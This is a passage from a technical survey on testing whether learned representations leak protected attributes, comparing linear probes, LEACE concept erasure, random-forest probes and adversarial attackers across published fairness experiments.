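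Choosing the probe without using the test data is better still. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that their test allows any amount of model selection on the training portion. In their ten-year review, Cerrato and colleagues use an automated search to choose and tune a probe on the training representations, then score it on held-out people. However large the search is, the final score is an unbiased estimate of the selected probe's performance.

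Selection among encoders is more worrying, because it makes the chosen encoder look fairer than it is. If 15 versions of an encoder each leak enough for a probe to reach a true accuracy of 55%, then with 300 test people and independent errors, the lowest of the 15 scores would average 50.0%. That score would be low by luck, so a developer who picked that version would need to test it on new people to find out how much it leaks.

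### Repeated splits

Many researchers divide the same data at random several times, retrain everything and average the scores. Unlike a single test set, this also shows how much the score changes when the encoder and the probe train on different people. But the scores are not independent, because the splits overlap. With two-thirds of the data used for training, as in the ten-year review, any two test sets share about a third of their members, and any two training sets share about two-thirds.

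If the scores from J splits have variance s², the usual formula gives their mean a variance of s²/J. A correction by Nadeau and Bengio replaces this with

s² (1/J + n_test/n_train).

With 15 splits and half as many test people as training people, the corrected standard error is 2.9 times the usual one. If the scores vary by two points from split to split, the corrected error is 1.5 points instead of 0.5. Extra splits barely reduce it, because the second term doesn't shrink as J grows. In their work on correction vectors, Cerrato and colleagues used this correction with 15 test folds to compare the fairness of interpretable encoders and their ordinary versions, and found no significant difference in most cases. They compared decisions and rankings, but the same correction applies to a probe's average score.

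## What can a linear probe detect, and what does it miss?

A linear probe's score is b + w·Z, where b is a number and w holds one weight for each coordinate of Z. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability that S = 1,

p(Z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·Z)),

and picks b and w to minimise the average log loss. This loss is −log p(Z) for a person with S = 1 and −log(1 − p(Z)) for a person with S = 0, so confident mistakes cost the most.

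Suppose the fit starts from w = 0. The best constant prediction is π, the share of people with S = 1, and the slope of the average loss with respect to w at that point is

−E[(S − π)Z] = −Cov(Z, S) = −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean representations of the two groups. The loss therefore falls fastest when w moves in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀. If the means are equal, the slope is zero. Log loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in b and w, so a point with zero slope is the lowest point, and the fitted probe ignores Z and gives everyone the probability π.

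When the means do differ, a linear probe can be as good as any classifier. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, consider two normal groups with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best linear probe then has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function and

d² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀),

and no classifier of any kind can beat it. Because d combines all the coordinates, many faint differences can add up to a large one. If thirty independent coordinates each differ by 0.2 standard deviations, any one of them has an AUROC of only 0.56, but the best weighted sum reaches 0.78.

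A probe's AUROC can also be low because many of the texts contain no sign of the group. Hai and Li study collections in which only a share α of the texts contains any. If α is 0.3 and the probe separates those texts perfectly, its AUROC is α² + 2α(1 − α) + ½(1 − α)², or about 0.755. A nonlinear probe has the same limit, because the other 70% of texts give it no information about the group.

### Linear guardedness

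*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defined guardedness relative to a given family of classifiers. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) generalised the definition and worked out exactly when it holds for linear predictors. A representation Z linearly guards a protected attribute S if, for any convex loss, such as log loss or squared error, no predictor of the form b + w·Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.

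For binary S, with people in both groups, their theorem makes these three statements equivalent:

- Z linearly guards S.
- The groups have the same mean representation, μ₁ = μ₀.
- Every coordinate of Z has zero covariance with S.

The last two are equivalent because Cov(Z, S) = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀), and π(1 − π) is not zero.

To get from equal means to guardedness, take any linear predictor and any convex loss L. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within group s, therefore,

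E[L(b + w·Z, s) | S = s] ≥ L(b + w·μₛ, s) = L(b + w·μ, s),

where μ is the overall mean, which equals both group means. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs the same number, b + w·μ, for everyone. Every linear predictor thus does no better than some constant.

For the converse, it is enough to consider log loss. If no linear predictor beats the best constant, then w = 0 is optimal, so the gradient of the expected loss with respect to w is zero there. That gradient is −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀), so the means are equal.

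### What LEACE does to the data

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, edits finished vectors so that the group means coincide. For binary S and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, its formula simplifies to

r(z) = z − t(z)(μ₁ − μ₀), with t(z) = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) / d²,

where d² now uses the covariance of the whole population. The number t(z) is a linear score whose average is exactly one unit higher in group 1 than in group 0. Subtracting t(z) times the difference in means therefore closes the gap.

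Belrose and colleagues describe the same calculation geometrically:

1. Whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates correlate.
2. Delete the single direction along which the whitened group means differ.
3. Undo the whitening.

LEACE equalises the group means with the smallest mean squared change to z of any map that multiplies z by a matrix and adds a constant. For example, suppose the two groups are the same size and z has two coordinates. The first is A, a coin toss worth +1 or −1 that is independent of S. The second is A + T, where T is +1 in one group and −1 in the other. Setting the second coordinate to zero would equalise the means with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE subtracts only T, which is the second coordinate minus the first, so the output is (A, A) and the mean squared change is 1.

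Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies that the language model BERT had turned into vectors. Logistic regression could no longer predict gender from the edited vectors better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Iterative nullspace projection, an older method, repeatedly trains a linear classifier of the attribute and deletes the direction it uses. When they used both methods to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while the older method deleted 360 and still left accuracy above the majority-class rate.

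### A check that cannot fail

Suppose a data owner applies LEACE, runs the probe-to-chance check on the edited vectors and reports an AUROC of 0.5. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that this result is circular if the owner fitted LEACE on the same people. LEACE makes the group means in that sample exactly equal, so the optimal logistic probe gives everyone the same score. Every comparison between two people is then a tie, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5, even if a different classifier could predict S perfectly from the same vectors. The check might catch a programming error, but it provides no evidence about leakage.

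The result is not guaranteed for new people, because LEACE estimated the means and covariances from a sample. The paper shows that the remaining squared difference in means, measured in whitened coordinates, grows in proportion to the number of coordinates divided by the number of people used to fit LEACE. A linear probe on new people therefore tests how well the erasure carries over to them, but not whether a nonlinear attacker could recover S, as some did in the paper's experiments.

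Three erasers older than LEACE have the same problem. Belrose and colleagues show that mean projection, spectral attribute removal and fair PCA also guarantee equal means with suitable settings. Testing the 2013 encoder of Zemel and colleagues this way is nearly as circular, because a linear probe on its prototype probabilities largely measures what training already minimised.

### Same mean, different spread

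Suppose Z is a single number and the two groups are equal in size. Z is normal with mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. Because the means are equal, the fitted logistic score is constant, and both the balanced accuracy and the AUROC are 0.5.

But values far from zero are much more common in group 1. The two density curves cross where

⅓ e^(−z²/18) = e^(−z²/2), which gives z² = (9/4) ln 3 ≈ 2.47, or |z| ≈ 1.57.

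The best classifier predicts S = 1 whenever |z| is above 1.57. This is true of 60% of group 1 and 12% of group 0, so its balanced accuracy is ½(0.60 + 0.88) = 0.74.

A linear classifier can still beat chance here. The theorem covers convex losses, and the error rate is not convex, because the loss on a prediction jumps from 0 to 1 as the score crosses the threshold. The single cut "z above 1.57" picks out 30% of group 1 and 6% of group 0, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.62. Logistic regression doesn't find this cut because using it wouldn't reduce the log loss. In a real sample, though, the fitted weight is rarely exactly zero, so the scores still rank people by z or by −z, and an auditor who tunes the threshold for balanced accuracy could find the cut.

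Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is also equivalent to every linear score having the same average in both groups, which they call statistical parity. But a bank that approves people whose score is above a threshold can still approve the two groups at different rates. If it approved everyone with z above 1.57, it would approve 30% of one group and 6% of the other, even though the average z is the same in both. The lower rate is only 20% of the higher one, so this fails the 80% rule.

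When one group's distribution is skewed, a logistic probe can miss an even larger leak. Suppose everyone in group 0 has z = 0, while in group 1, 90% of people have z = 1 and 10% have z = −9. Both means are 0, so the optimal logistic probe is constant again. Yet the rule "z above ½" has a balanced accuracy of 0.95, and ranking people by z gives an AUROC of 0.90. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns more generally that equal means do not make every linear score uninformative under AUROC.

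### The exclusive-or

Now let Z have two independent coordinates, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. S is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the coordinates differ and 0 if they match. Group 0 consists of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and group 1 of (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both groups have the mean (½, ½), so the fitted logistic score is constant.

Neither coordinate alone contains any information about S, but together they determine it. The four points are the corners of a square, with each group on one diagonal, so no straight line can separate the groups. A line can classify at most three of the four points correctly, by cutting off one corner.

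An encoder could produce this pattern by storing a random bit for each person in one coordinate and a copy of that bit in the other, flipped if S = 1. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under a linear constraint would learn to hide protected attributes in nonlinear ways like this.

The table gives balanced accuracies for the three examples.

| Example | Optimal logistic probe | Best single linear cut | Best rule of any kind |
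|---|---|---|---|
| Different spread | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Skewed group | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A claim that erasure worked can therefore mean several things. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four: equal group means in a sample, failure of one fitted linear attacker, failure of every linear classifier, and full independence. In each row of the table, the means are equal and the logistic probe fails, but some linear classifier succeeds and Z depends on S.

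### Adding squares and products

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to polynomials. A polynomial predictor of degree N cannot achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant predictor if the groups have the same moments up to order N (the same averages for all products of up to N coordinates). A linear predictor can detect only differences in means, while a quadratic one can also detect differences in variances and covariances.

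An easy fix is to give the logistic regression the squares and products of the coordinates as extra inputs. In the different-spread example, the true log-odds of S = 1 are 0.44z² − 1.10, so a probe with z² as an input can learn the best rule exactly. In the exclusive-or example, the product of the two coordinates is enough.

A quadratic probe, which adds the squares and pairwise products of the coordinates as inputs, also has limits. It fails if S is the exclusive-or of three coordinates, because the groups then have the same means and covariances. The number of inputs also grows quickly, from 495 for 30 coordinates to about 296,000 for the 768 coordinates of a typical BERT vector, which is far more than the number of people in most audits.

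Differences in covariance matter in practice. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) presents an eraser for language-model and image representations. The eraser first runs LEACE to equalise the means, then removes the strongest differences in covariance, and then targets whatever a neural network can still detect.

Equalising the covariances completely can make the classes easier to tell apart. Quirke and Belrose derived a method that does this by applying a different transformation to each class, and tested it by training image classifiers on the edited pictures. Some modern networks eventually reached a lower loss than on the original pictures, because each class's transformation had left a recognisable pattern. They concluded that the known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable. An auditor who checked only the means and covariances of such data would find them equal and miss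 the class information that the erasure had added.

### Leaks through a later classifier

When Z is linearly guarded for S, the outputs of a linear model applied to Z can still reveal S. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a classifier with several output classes can leak a guarded binary attribute even if each class score is linear in Z. They bound the leak when the later task is binary.

In the different-spread example, suppose a bank scores three products for each applicant as −z − 1.57, 0 and z − 1.57, and assigns the product with the highest score. People with |z| below 1.57 get the middle product, and everyone else gets one of the other two. All three scores are linear and have the same average in both groups, but anyone who sees the assigned product can predict S with a balanced accuracy of 0.74.

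On the biographies, Belrose and colleagues measured how much more often a classifier recognised the correct profession for one gender than for the other. LEACE cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because linear guardedness doesn't guarantee equal recognition rates. Still, a buyer who trains a new model on guarded vectors may bring back much of the disparity.

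### The case for linear probes

A common argument for linear probes in research on how models work is that a more flexible probe might learn to solve the task itself, so its accuracy would be weak evidence of what the model had represented. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used linear probes for this reason. The concern is reasonable in that research but not in a privacy or fairness audit. A hostile bank can also use a flexible classifier, and if it recovers S, it doesn't matter how much the classifier had to learn to do so.

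The statistical argument for linear probes is stronger. A linear probe has one weight per coordinate, so it is less likely than a flexible probe to fit accidental patterns in a small training set, and its score varies less from sample to sample. It is also easy to tune. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tuned one setting for logistic regression, the strength of the penalty on large weights, and eight for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

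One study compared five kinds of probe, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, two of which were about a person's sex or gender. The inputs were internal activations of the language model Gemma 2. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, logistic regression had the highest test AUROC more often than any other probe. The comparison may slightly favour logistic regression, because the study tried ten configurations of each method. Ten is enough to cover the range of logistic regression's one setting well, but it covers very few of the possible combinations for a method with eight settings.

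In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer trained a linear layer and a neural network with one hidden layer to predict sensitive attributes from the embeddings of eleven families of language models. The eight datasets had labels such as the gender of a biography's subject, the identity groups mentioned in a comment or the use of African-American English in a tweet. The study compared the two classifiers under otherwise identical settings, using the area under the precision-recall curve in four-fold cross-validation.

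The linear layer did better overall, but by only 0.079 standard deviations (t = 4.977, p < 0.01), and the difference varied between datasets. The linear layer was ahead by 0.35 standard deviations on CrowS-Pairs, a set of handwritten stereotypes. The neural network was ahead by 0.47 on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and by 0.55 on the tweets, although training failed to converge for many models there.

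Jigsaw, the largest dataset, is the most informative exception. It had 10 to 20 times as many training examples as two of the other hate-speech collections. To find out whether the neural network had merely learned quirks of Jigsaw's labels, Schröder and colleagues trained both classifiers on Jigsaw and tested them on other datasets. The neural network still did better, so it had probably learned something beyond those quirks that the linear layer could not express. Schröder and colleagues recommend trying linear models first, especially since most bias benchmarks are small, and say that nonlinear models could do better on larger benchmarks with careful validation.

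These results may not apply to a representation that someone has tried to clean, because both comparisons used embeddings from models that had not been edited to hide the attribute. Much of the information in such embeddings is in the differences between group means, which linear probes detect best. LEACE removes those differences, and training an encoder against a linear adversary tends to remove them too. A linear probe is therefore likely to miss any leak that remains, even if it did well on the original embeddings.

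## What does a random forest find that a linear probe misses, and the reverse?

A linear probe combines all the coordinates of Z into one score, and it tends to fail when the groups have the same mean. A random forest splits on one coordinate at a time and does not need the means to differ, so it can detect leaks that survive LEACE and similar methods. However, it is poor at adding up many small differences.

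### How a random forest works

A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether coordinate 7 is above 0.4. A random forest combines the answers of many trees. Tomita, Browne and colleagues (2015), in *Random Projection Forests*, describe the usual algorithm, which the statistician Leo Breiman popularised in 2001:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which has as many people as the training set but picks them at random with replacement. Some people appear several times and others not at all.
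2. Put the whole sample in one node and choose a random subset of the coordinates, often about the square root of their number.
3. For each chosen coordinate, sort the people by its value and try a cut halfway between each pair of neighbours. Keep the cut that makes the two sides purest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side until everyone in a node has the same S. These final nodes are the tree's leaves.
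5. Grow a few hundred trees like this. To classify a new person, follow the person's vector down each tree to a leaf, and average the trees' votes.

Step 3 usually measures purity with the Gini impurity. If a share f of the people in a node have S = 1, its impurity is

I = 2f(1 − f),

which is 0 for a pure node and 0.5 for an even mix. The gain from a cut is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of the two sides, weighted by the number of people in each.

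The resampling and the random subsets make the trees differ from one another. Tomita and his co-authors explain that trees only slightly better than chance can combine into a good classifier if their errors are not too correlated.

### Two cuts for unequal spread

In the earlier example, where Z is a single number with standard deviation 1 in one group and 3 in the other, the optimal logistic probe scores 0.50. A tree with only two cuts reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.73, and the best possible is 0.74. The best first cut is at about z = 2.05 (or, equally, −2.05). About 25% of the wider group lies above 2.05 but only 2% of the narrower group, and the cut lowers the impurity from 0.50 to 0.44. The best second cut, at about −1.9, separates the other tail and lowers the average impurity to 0.37. The tree then predicts the wider group outside the two cuts and the narrower group between them.

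The exclusive-or is harder for a tree because each cut is chosen for its immediate gain. A first cut on either coordinate has zero gain, because both sides still contain equal numbers from each group, even though a second cut on the other coordinate would then separate the groups perfectly. If Z has only those two coordinates, the tree separates the groups anyway, by accident, because either coordinate works for the first cut.

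Suppose S depends on an exclusive-or of two coordinates of Z, and Z has 48 other coordinates unrelated to S. Neither of the two predicts S on its own, so a tree's first cut uses one of them only 4% of the time. The tree may still use them in later cuts, but each cut divides the remaining people, and 1,000 training people allow only about ten cuts in a row. A forest may therefore need far more people to detect an exclusive-or than to detect a difference in spread.

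### Perfect training accuracy

A forest grown this way is right about nearly everyone in its training set even if Z is pure noise. Each tree keeps cutting until its leaves are pure, so it has memorised the group of everyone in its bootstrap sample. A given person is in about 63% of the samples, because the chance of being drawn at least once in n draws is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.63.

In a forest of 100 trees, about 63 have memorised the group of a given person in the training data, enough to outvote the others even if they are all wrong. An auditor should therefore expect a training accuracy of 99% or 100% whether or not the representation leaks the protected attribute, and can tell the difference only by testing the trees on people outside their training samples.

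### Fifty faint differences

Now suppose the groups are equal in size and Z has 50 independent normal coordinates with variance 1, each with a mean that is 0.2 higher in group 1. The distance between the group means is d = 0.2√50 ≈ 1.41. The best rule of any kind adds up the coordinates and cuts the total halfway between the groups, which gives a balanced accuracy of

Φ(d/2) = Φ(0.707) ≈ 0.76.

The best cut on a single coordinate reaches only Φ(0.1) ≈ 0.54.

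The forest has to approximate the sum with single-coordinate cuts. In principle it can come fairly close. A majority vote of the 50 coordinates, each cut at its midpoint, would reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.71. But a fully grown tree trained on 1,000 people assigns each person to a group after roughly ten cuts. Ten midpoint cuts on different coordinates would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.60 even if every leaf had the right label, and in practice each leaf's label depends on very few people.

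The cuts also become unreliable as the nodes shrink. When a cut is at the midpoint of a coordinate, 54% of group 1 and 46% of group 0 lie above it, a difference of 8 percentage points. In a node with 50 people from each group, the standard error of that difference is 10 points, so about one time in five, more of group 0 than group 1 lies above the cut. Averaging hundreds of trees helps, but the trees all learn from the same 1,000 people and share many of the same sampling errors.

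A linear rule uses the data much more efficiently here. One that weights each coordinate by the difference between the groups' sample means reaches about 0.72 on new people after training on 200 people and about 0.75 after training on 1,000.

### Why the orientation of the coordinates matters

If we rotate the vectors in this example so that one axis points from one group mean to the other, the whole difference of 1.41 lies along that axis. A single cut on it then has a balanced accuracy of 0.76, which makes the forest's task easy. The rotation doesn't change how much information Z contains about the protected attribute, and logistic regression makes the same predictions before and after, provided any penalty on its weight vector w depends only on the length of w.

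Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, tested the effect of rotation on real data. Across 45 datasets with ordinary columns such as age or weight, random forests and other tree-based models beat neural networks when there were about 10,000 training examples, however long the models were tuned. But when the numerical classification datasets were randomly rotated, so that each new column was a mixture of the old ones, the neural networks outperformed the tree-based models.

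Grinsztajn and colleagues' explanation is that the columns of a table usually mean something individually, which suits a method that splits on one column at a time. A learner that is unaffected by rotating the data has to learn which directions matter. In the worst case, the number of examples it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns, a result they take from the computer scientist Andrew Ng. A forest therefore has the advantage if the encoder stores S in one or two of fifty coordinates.

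*TabPFN* (2022), which introduced a neural network for small tables, also found that gradient-boosted trees are "highly sensitive to rotations". *Back To The Roots* (2023) explains that, for particle-physics data, tree-based models depend on the data being oriented so that its columns have a physical meaning.

The coordinates of a representation often have no such individual meaning. For example, the Variational Fair Autoencoder's training pushes Z towards a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, so this part of the training does not encourage information about S to line up with an axis. The rotation experiments did not involve audits, though, and how much a forest loses will depend on the encoder.

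Some forests split on combinations of coordinates rather than single coordinates. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) lists several kinds, including rotation forests, which rotate the data differently for each tree, and canonical correlation forests, which use the labels to compute good split directions at each node. Tomita and his co-authors developed a version that tries random sums and differences of a few coordinates. It was significantly more accurate than an ordinary forest on a collection of 105 benchmark datasets.

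A forest that splits on random directions can fail to find a good first split when the signal is spread over every coordinate. In a simulation by Tomita and colleagues, twenty coordinates add up to about −0.1 in one class and +0.1 in the other, while nineteen of them have the same distribution in both. A linear probe can separate the classes by summing the coordinates. No forest in the comparison found a good first split, even though two of them tried 8,000 random directions, because nearly all directions in twenty dimensions are close to perpendicular to the one that separates the classes.

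An auditor could get around this by fitting a logistic probe on some of the training people and giving its score to the forest as an extra coordinate. The forest should then train on different people, because the score predicts the attribute better for the people used to fit the probe than for new people.

### The Variational Fair Autoencoder experiments

Louizos and colleagues used both probes in 2015, and each probe found leaks that the other missed or underestimated. Their encoder takes the record X and S and outputs a normal distribution for each person, from which it draws Z. A decoder then reconstructs the record from Z and S, so Z does not need to encode S. A further penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, penalizes differences between the groups' averages on 500 random nonlinear functions of Z. The researchers tested the encoder with this penalty (VFAE) and without it (VAE), along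 with the 2013 prototype encoder of Zemel and colleagues (LFR), with 50 prototypes.

The three fairness datasets used the same training, validation and test splits as the 2013 work. A chart shows the results without printing the accuracies, but the text describes the main findings.

| Dataset | Records | Coordinates in the VAE's and VFAE's Z | What the probes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 30 | All encoders appeared invariant |
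| Adult | 45,222 | 50 | The forest recovered information about S from LFR |
| Health | 147,473 | 50 | Both probes beat chance on the VAE, but only the forest did on VFAE and LFR |

The Adult result shows why a forest is useful. Of the three encoders, LFR had the highest accuracy for income and the smallest difference between the groups' predicted outcomes, but the forest could still predict S from LFR's prototype probabilities. LFR's training equalises only the groups' average probabilities, which are what a linear probe depends on.

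On the Health dataset, which records whether patients spent time in hospital, the extra penalty removed the information about patients' age that logistic regression could detect, but the random forest could still detect age. Someone who ran only the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that VFAE had hidden it.

On German credit, neither probe detected the protected attribute in the LFR representation, but predictions made from that representation still differed between the groups. Either both probes missed remaining information about the attribute, or the difference was sampling error, which is hard to rule out with so few people.

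The paper is inconsistent about which attribute the encoders had to hide. Its text gives S as age for Adult and sex for German credit, but a figure caption for Adult refers to males and females. Botros and Tomczak, who used the same splits, give sex for Adult and age for German credit, so the two are probably swapped in the text. A swap changes the baseline, because on German credit always predicting the majority class is right about 69% of the time for sex and 80% for age. The paper's chart includes the chance rate, so its comparisons can still be valid, but anyone who took the attribute from the text and looked up the baseline elsewhere could be off by 11 points.

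The probes received a random draw from each person's distribution instead of its mean, because the extra noise helped with invariance. The results therefore apply only if the owner releases one such draw per person. If a buyer could obtain the mean, or average many draws, the probes might find more.

In the paper's remaining two experiments, the information to be hidden was not a protected attribute, and the linear probe was more accurate than the forest in both. The first used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products, and the encoder had to hide which of two product categories a review came from. Chance accuracy was 0.5. The linear probe, a logistic regression, beat the forest in all 12 pairings of categories, by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. Its accuracy ranged from 0.562 to 0.599, and the forest's from 0.533 to 0.562.

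The 12 pairings are not independent, since each pair of categories appears twice with source and target swapped. Still, such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A plausible explanation is that the leak consisted of many faint differences, as in the example with 50 coordinates. Differences of only 0.055 standard deviations in each of 50 coordinates could produce a linear accuracy of 0.58, and the best single cut would then be right 51% of the time. The paper did not test this explanation.

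Louizos and his co-authors described these accuracies as "towards random chance". That is a fair comparison with the original reviews, but a classifier that is 59.9% accurate on two equal-sized groups still predicts positive for one group about 20 percentage points more often than for the other.

They also converted the logistic probe's error rate ε into the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 at chance and 2 for perfect separation. For kitchen products paired with electronics, the linear probe's accuracy of 0.565 gives a distance of 0.26. The forest's 0.533 would have given 0.13, so the choice of probe alone can halve the reported leakage.

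The other experiment used the Extended Yale B collection, which contains photographs of 38 people's faces. The encoder had to hide which of five directions the light came from.

| Input to the probe | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.961 | 0.952 |
| VFAE representation | 0.565 | 0.435 |

The paper gives no chance rate for this test. If the five lighting directions were equally common, chance would be 0.20, and both probes would be far above it. The encoder removed a lot of information about the lighting, but a lot remained. Using the forest alone would have understated how much remained, because its accuracy was 13 points lower than the linear probe's.

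### Later comparisons

*A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2020) gives the clearest numbers on both probes. It compares a new encoder, which does not receive the protected attribute S as an input, with several older ones. On COMPAS, S was whether a defendant was African American, and always predicting the larger group was right 51% of the time. On Adult, S was sex and the rate was 67%. Both probes used the default settings of the scikit-learn library. The ranges below cover different settings of each encoder.

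| Encoder | Dataset | Majority-class rate | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFR | COMPAS | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VFAE | COMPAS | 0.51 | 0.45–0.59 | 0.96–1.00 |
| PPVAE (a privacy autoencoder) | COMPAS | 0.51 | 0.46–0.62 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Their own encoder | COMPAS | 0.51 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.52–0.56 |
| FFVAE (a fair autoencoder) | Adult | 0.67 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.61–0.64 |
| CFAIR (adversarial) | Adult | 0.67 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.63–0.67 |

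In the LFR row, the logistic probe is exactly at chance but the forest is almost always right, which is a strong warning against testing only with linear probes. The VFAE row is nearly as strong a warning, because the forest never scored below 0.96. Almost every defendant's group was recoverable even at the settings where logistic regression did no better than guessing.

On Adult, the forest identified sex from VFAE representations with 0.81 to 0.95 accuracy, and from LFR representations with 0.98 accuracy. The VFAE result seems to contradict the original VFAE paper, which judged VFAE the best at removing S from this dataset. But Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trained a version that did not use the task label, and chose the network sizes themselves. They attribute the leak to the encoder's use of S as an input, which allows Z to contain information about S that is not in X.

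Their own encoder shows the opposite pattern on COMPAS. The linear probe reached 0.54 to 0.60 and the forest only 0.52 to 0.56. With 1,852 people in the test set, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.3 points, so the linear probe detected a leak even at its lowest score. Using only the forest, which they describe as the more sophisticated attack, would have made the encoder look closer to invariant than it was.

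In the two Adult rows of the table, the forest mostly scored below the majority-class rate, as flexible probes tend to do when they find little signal. These scores are consistent with the representation leaking the protected attribute weakly or not at all.

Machado de Freitas and Geiger (2022), in *FUNCK*, ran a much larger comparison, with over 6,000 trained models on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. They used logistic regression and a forest of 100 trees as probes, and trained and tested both on people the encoder had not seen. This avoids a problem if the encoder treats its training data differently from new records, but it leaves few people for the probes. On COMPAS, each test fold had about 250 people, so a single score has a margin of roughly ±6 points.

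Machado de Freitas and Geiger found substantial leakage overall, and more of it when the representation had more coordinates than it needed. A version of VFAE without the maximum mean discrepancy penalty leaked more than their own encoder. Like Rodríguez-Gálvez and his co-authors, they suspected that the cause was giving the protected attribute S to the encoder.

Many studies still run just one kind of probe. Botros and Tomczak used only logistic regression, so their results reveal little about the leaks that a forest found in similar encoders. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* used only a forest, which predicted sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.68 to 0.95 across the study's five encoders. These scores are ample evidence of leakage, but they are lower bounds on it, and a linear probe might have done better on the encoders that scored lowest.

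The choice of probe matters especially after erasure. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) applied LEACE to representations of chest X-rays, and nonlinear probes still recovered some demographic information. The study's main measure of encoding was linear, so it could not detect that information.

Both probes can also perform poorly when the representation retains all the information about S. Cerrato and colleagues built one of their encoders entirely from invertible functions, so anyone who knew the inverse could reconstruct the input and predict S from Z as well as from the original record. They acknowledge that the encoder only obscures the information about S, but found the groups "reasonably hard to distinguish" in its output.

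## What happened when stronger attackers were tried?

Since 2018, several groups have tried a different or stronger classifier on vectors where a first probe scored at chance. The second attack has usually recovered some of the protected attribute, in one case raising accuracy from 50% to 85%.

### An adversary at chance, an attacker above it

Elazar and Goldberg ran an early experiment of this kind on tweets. Their encoder predicted either whether the emojis they had deleted from a tweet were happy or sad, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The protected attribute was the author's race, gender or age. An earlier algorithm had inferred the race labels from authors' locations and words, so these labels are a proxy that largely reflects dialect. Each group wrote half of the tweets with each task label, so chance accuracy for guessing the attribute is 50%.

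Elazar and Goldberg trained the encoder against an adversary with one hidden layer, whose accuracy stayed around 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Protected attribute | Classifier trained directly on the tweets | Attacker, encoder trained without an adversary | Attacker, encoder trained with an adversary |
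|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

In the first row, the encoder removed a little over half of the attacker's advantage over chance in predicting race. Judged only by the adversary's own accuracy of 49.0%, it would have appeared to remove race completely. For gender, it removed only 1.6 points out of 10.1.

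With 10,000 tweets in the test set, the standard error is about half a point, so sampling error can't explain scores this high. The gender and age results are less certain, because those tweets came from only 436 people. If the same people's tweets were in both the training and the test data, the attacker could have recognised individual writers.

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder had removed the information only from the tweets it trained on. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the information remained even in tweets used many times in adversarial training. On 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder, the attacker identified race with 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.0% on the original test set.

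### Why the same architecture succeeded later

Elazar and Goldberg called the gap between the two scores surprising. It probably arose because the adversary trained against an encoder that kept changing, while the attacker trained on a fixed one.

If the adversary is linear with weights w, the gradient of its loss with respect to a vector Z is a multiple of w, so gradient reversal pushes the vectors only along w. It does not reduce differences between the groups at right angles to w. If the group means are 0.3 standard deviations apart in such a direction, the adversary's accuracy is 50%, while the best classifier's is Φ(0.15) = 56%.

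The adversary will gradually shift to the difference it is missing. But as it shifts, training stops pushing the groups together along its old direction, and they can separate there again, especially if that helps to predict Y. The adversary's accuracy can therefore stay near 50% throughout training even though the groups never become alike.

Elazar and Goldberg tried an ensemble of five adversaries with different random starting weights, which is harder to evade than a single adversary because the encoder has to evade all five at once. The ensemble reduced the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8% for race on the sentiment task, from 58.5% to 54.1% for gender and from 57.3% to 55.7% for age. With ten adversaries, the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

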